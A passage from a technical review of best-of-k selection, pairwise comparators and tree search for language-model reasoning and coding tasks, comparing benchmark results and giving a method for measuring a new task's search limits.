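Generating eight patches cost about 90 cents per issue, and selecting among them with one vote on each pair added only 7 cents. On the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM-Plus, by contrast, judging used 98% of all tokens, because the solutions are short. That many tokens could have generated several hundred solutions per problem instead of eight, and the experiments don't show how well a majority vote among that many solutions would do.

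### Giving the comparator more to read

The clearest evidence that recognising correct answers matters comes from a test that kept the patches the same. Qwen3.6-27B had written eight patches per issue, and a perfect selector would have solved 79.2% of the issues. The comparators first saw only the issue and the patches, and then could also access the repository.

To measure the edge, Sunkaraneni and colleagues used pairs with one correct and one incorrect patch. If the comparator declares a tie on a fraction $\tau$ of these pairs and is right on a fraction $a$ of the rest, its edge is

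$$\hat\sigma=(1-\tau)\left(a-\tfrac12\right),$$

which amounts to counting each tie as half right. Without the repository, the comparator tied on 32% of pairs and was right on 56% of the others, an edge of 0.04. With the repository it was right on 63%, and the edge rose to 0.09. The share of issues solved went from 67.0% to 69.6%.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues report that recovery rose from 24% to 40%. Those figures imply that a single attempt solves about 63.2% of the issues. Elsewhere they give 66.4% as the average for this generator's patches, and with that baseline recovery would rise from 5% to 25%. With either baseline, the comparator chose better because it had more information, but its judgments were much slower.

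### Other tasks and simpler rules

The same approach gave very different results across tasks and generators:

| Task and generator | Average attempt | Simple rule | Learned selector | Perfect selector | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, levels 4–5 (Qwen2.5-3B) | 48.8% | 58.6% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 85% |
| GSM-Plus (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 49.1% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 83.6% | 77% |
| Software issues (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) | 53.8% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
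| Software issues (Qwen3.6-27B) | 66.4% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| LiveCodeBench (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) | 70.2% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 81.0% | 46% |
| miniF2F-hard (Goedel-Prover-V2-8B) | 19.5% | – | 25.0% | 32.3% | 43% |
| Software issues (Gemma-4-31B) | 56.0% | 62.6% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

The simple rule was a majority vote in mathematics, the visible tests on LiveCodeBench, and the patch most similar to the others for software issues. (The 72.3% for Qwen3.6-27B comes from a separate run of comparisons, not from the repository test.)

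Recovery was higher where comparators had a larger edge. The edge was 0.40 on MATH, 0.38 on GSM-Plus and 0.18 on LiveCodeBench. The tasks, generators and judges all differ, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the repository test.

Comparisons also worked better than critics when there were more answers to choose from. On GSM-Plus, comparators recovered between 77% and 80% of the possible gain with two, four or eight solutions. Critics alone recovered about 54% with two solutions and 40% with eight. With eight, several solutions tied for the critics' top score on 93% of problems, so the scores couldn't identify the best one.

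On the formal proofs of miniF2F, the selector raised the number of correct proofs from 32 to 41 out of 164, an improvement that could be due to chance ($p=0.064$). By design, the selector had no access to Lean's results. In practice, someone who wanted the proofs would run Lean on all five candidates and get 53 correct ones.

On two other benchmarks, a check that takes little compute did as well as the learned selector. On LiveCodeBench, filtering programs by the visible tests solved exactly as many problems as the learned selector did. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, the first of five plans worked 59.5% of the time, and both the learned selector and a simple plan checker raised this to 99.0%. The learned selector used 114 million tokens, while generating plans until the checker accepted one would have used 6 million.

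With Gemma's patches, picking the shortest one solved 62.8%, more than the learned selector did. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same rule solved only 29.4%, far less than choosing at random, so it cannot generally replace judging the patches. Always taking Gemma's first patch solved 61.8%, compared with an average of 56.0% for all eight. This difference is too large to be chance if the eight attempts were alike, so the first attempts probably differed in some way.

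Selection added at most one point on two tests of everyday reasoning, SocialIQA and AlphaNLI. It made the results worse on CommonGen, as described in the section on faulty checks.

All these experiments choose among finished answers while the final verifier is hidden, so the search has a single step in the terms of the polynomial guarantee. A software agent may take dozens of actions to write a patch, but the selector judges none of them. The results support the part of the theory about choosing from a set of proposals. They do not test whether reliable choices at each of many steps produce a correct answer, a limit that Sunkaraneni and colleagues acknowledge.

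### Tree search against best-of-k

Tree search judges unfinished answers, so its results come closer to testing the multi-step case. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Every method used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator and the same neural step checker, which was built to go with that model.

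Best-of-8, choosing by the checker's score for the finished answer, got 72.7% right on average. Beam search got up to 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%, both statistically tied with best-of-8. But the tree searches generated considerably more tokens, so they would probably have scored lower than best-of-8 at equal compute. At least one of the eight samples was correct 79.8% of the time, so the checker sometimes failed to choose a correct answer that was among the samples.

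Greedy best-first search did far worse, at 46.0%. It stops at the first finished answer it reaches, so it relies heavily on early scores. A version that favoured longer partial answers reached only 48.1%.

The checker's scores were less reliable earlier in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-k uses the scores where they are most reliable, while a tree search also uses them to discard partial answers. Drawing more proposals didn't compensate for the weaker early scores, as a search that kept only the best-scoring next step did no better with 20 proposals per step than with 6.

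### A tree search with limited width

*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gain. It starts from the observation that ordinary tree search uses much of its budget near the root. On large logic puzzles, the deepest partial answer that Monte Carlo tree search checked averaged only 4.7 steps.

Their method, width-limited tree search, keeps at most $W$ partial answers of each length. Once a length is full, the program may extend only partial answers of that length or longer. Within this limit it can go back and extend any earlier partial answer that now looks better. If answers have at most $D$ steps and the search stops after $N$ finished answers, it generates at most

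$$WD+N$$

partial and finished answers. With $W=8$, $D=16$ and $N=16$, this is 144. On the same puzzles, the method checked partial answers up to 10.4 steps long on average.

The full version adds two features. After finishing an answer, it deletes all partial answers that share its first step, which makes room for other approaches. It also stops early if two finished answers agree. The table gives averages for Qwen3-14B over two years of AIME problems, LiveCodeBench and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles:

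| Method | Generator tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 22,100 | 39.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 36,400 | 38.8% |
| Beam search | 20,800 | 41.3% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 32,900 | 38.7% |
| Width-limited, basic version | 20,900 | 41.7% |
| Width-limited, full version | 29,700 | 45.7% |

The basic version beats best-of-10 by 2.3 points and beam search by only 0.4. The full version does much better, but its tree is not the only reason. Stopping when two answers agreed raised accuracy on ZebraLogic from 57.5% to 63.6%. Best-of-k, where the answer was selected by score alone, might also have improved if agreement had been used.

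The comparison also leaves out the tokens used for checking. Qwen3-14B checked its own steps, with its longer "thinking" mode on for checking and off for writing. Best-of-10 needs ten checks per problem. On the 2024 AIME, width-limited search wrote about 32,600 tokens per problem in steps of at most 512 tokens, so it needed at least 64 checks. Counting the checks could therefore change the ranking. Wei and colleagues call for a standard way of reporting compute in tree search, which would make such differences visible.

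Search also takes longer because later steps must wait for earlier ones. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, width-limited search took 8.3 seconds per problem and best-of-16 took 1.2.

### What a weaker step checker does

Xu and colleagues repeated the Llama test with a worse step checker, replacing a network trained to score reasoning steps with Llama-3.1-8B checking its own steps. A single attempt without search solved 39.6% of the problems.

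| Method | Trained checker | Llama as its own checker |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 54.3% | 40.2% |
| Beam search | 56.9% | 42.5% |
| Q*, another tree search | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| Width-limited search | 62.4% | 45.1% |

With the weaker checker, sixteen samples were barely better than one. Q* lost nearly all of its lead over best-of-k, and width-limited search's lead shrank from 8.2 points to 4.9. Some of the remaining lead may come from the agreement rule, which doesn't depend on the checker.

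*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) tests how the choice of score affects beam search. When the score was based on the generator's own probabilities, keeping four partial answers instead of one made no difference for Qwen and lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. With a trained step checker, the same change raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. A wider search compares more candidates, so it has more chances to pick one whose score is too high by accident.

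How a checker is trained also affects how well search works. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared training methods using the same generator and a beam search that kept four partial answers. With 12 continuations of each partial answer, search guided by the best-trained checker scored 4.9 points higher on each of two mathematics benchmarks than search guided by a checker trained only on final outcomes.

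Tree search has a better record on programs than on competition mathematics in one comparison at equal compute. Xu and colleagues at Harvard and MIT, whose bidirectional search scores partial answers by the smaller goals they meet, compared it with majority voting and with Monte Carlo tree search guided by a step checker:

| Generator and task | Majority vote | Monte Carlo tree search | Bidirectional search |
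|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 38.3% | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME | 46.7% | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 30.3% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, LiveCodeBench | 29.4% | 34.0% | 37.1% |

On AIME, ordinary tree search matched or did worse than majority voting. On LiveCodeBench, it scored four to five points higher than majority voting, and search with smaller goals scored seven to eight points higher. But majority voting is a weak way to choose among programs, because two correct programs are seldom identical. Best-of-k with a good selector might have closed part of the gap.

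Tree search seems less suited to open-ended questions, where even checking the final answer requires judgment. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge model scored either finished responses, to select the best one, or partial responses, to guide beam search. Selecting from finished responses gave steadily better results as their number grew. Beam search usually beat a single direct response, but it did worse than one with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, especially when the search budget was small.

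### Measuring a new task

Someone with a new task can find out what limits a search before building one. The first test, which needs no step checker, is to draw 16 complete answers to each of about 100 problems and run the final verifier on them. If the verifier will be available at inference time and most problems have a few correct answers, best-of-k is enough. If the verifier won't be available, the intended selector can be run on the same answers and its failures sorted, as in the software experiment, into problems with no correct candidate and problems where the selector failed to choose one.

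If correct answers are too rare, the next question is whether steps are easier. This takes five measurements:

1. Divide some correct answers into steps and count them. The longest give an estimate of $L$.
2. Collect partial answers from trial runs of the search, draw 20 next steps from each, and label every step as sound or unsound. The share of sound steps estimates the coverage $\alpha$.
3. Run the critic on the labelled steps. Its rejection rate on unsound steps estimates $\beta$, and its rejection rate on sound steps estimates the false-alarm rate $\gamma$.
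4. Show the comparator pairs of one sound and one unsound step, in both orders, and calculate the edge $\hat\sigma$ from its ties and correct choices.
5. Repeat the votes on the same pairs. If a majority of 15 is no more accurate than a majority of 3, the votes share mistakes, and the formulas for $m$ and $r$ will be too optimistic.

Labelling partial answers is the hardest part. The final verifier can help, even if it will be hidden in actual use. If a random completion of a partial answer passes the verifier, the partial answer was valid. If 50 completions all fail, the partial answer may be a dead end or merely difficult to complete, and a person has to decide which. The person must also judge whether the step made progress.

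The guarantee depends on the worst partial answers, so averages can mislead. Suppose a task has 10 steps, the search is allowed to fail 10% of the time, and comparators are right on 60% of pairs. At a step where half the proposals are sound, the formula requires 11 proposals, and a knockout tournament among them takes about 3,400 calls in total. If only 2% are sound, the step requires 265 proposals and about 99,000 calls. If one of the ten steps has only 2% sound proposals and the rest have 50%, average coverage is still 45%, but that one step accounts for about three quarters of the calls.

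| What the sample shows | What limits the search | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| At some partial answers, none of 20 proposals is sound | Coverage | Another generator, a tool such as code execution, or a hint |
| Sound steps appear, but the comparator picks them only about half the time | Edge | Tests, or more context for the judge |
| Extra votes don't improve accuracy | Shared mistakes | A different judge or a different kind of check |
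| Steps pass the checks, but answers don't get finished | Number of steps | Larger steps, or a check for progress |

The size of the edge also determines whether voting is practical. Suppose a system chooses one of eight finished answers by comparing all pairs, with at most a 2.5% chance of a selection error. It would need 25 votes per pair at the edge measured on MATH, 485 at the edge of the comparator with repository access, and more than 2,400 without that access. These counts hold only if the votes are independent and the edge is the same on every pair.

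Measuring a small edge also takes a large sample. With $n$ independent pairs and no ties, the standard error of the edge is about $0.5/\sqrt n$, so distinguishing 0.04 from zero takes more than 600 pairs. Coverage is uncertain in small samples too. If none of 20 proposals is sound, the true coverage could still be as high as 14%.

Results on small groups of hard problems need the same caution. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (Hong, Yu and Pan, 2026) tested checkers on the MATH problems that a model trained by reinforcement learning never solved in 16 attempts. When choosing among 16 answers, two standard checkers were each right 1.7% of the time and a new checker 6.9%, compared with 2.7% for random choice. These percentages are consistent with a group of 58 problems, on which each standard checker got one right and the new checker got four. With so few successes, the test can't show that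 the standard checkers are worse than chance.
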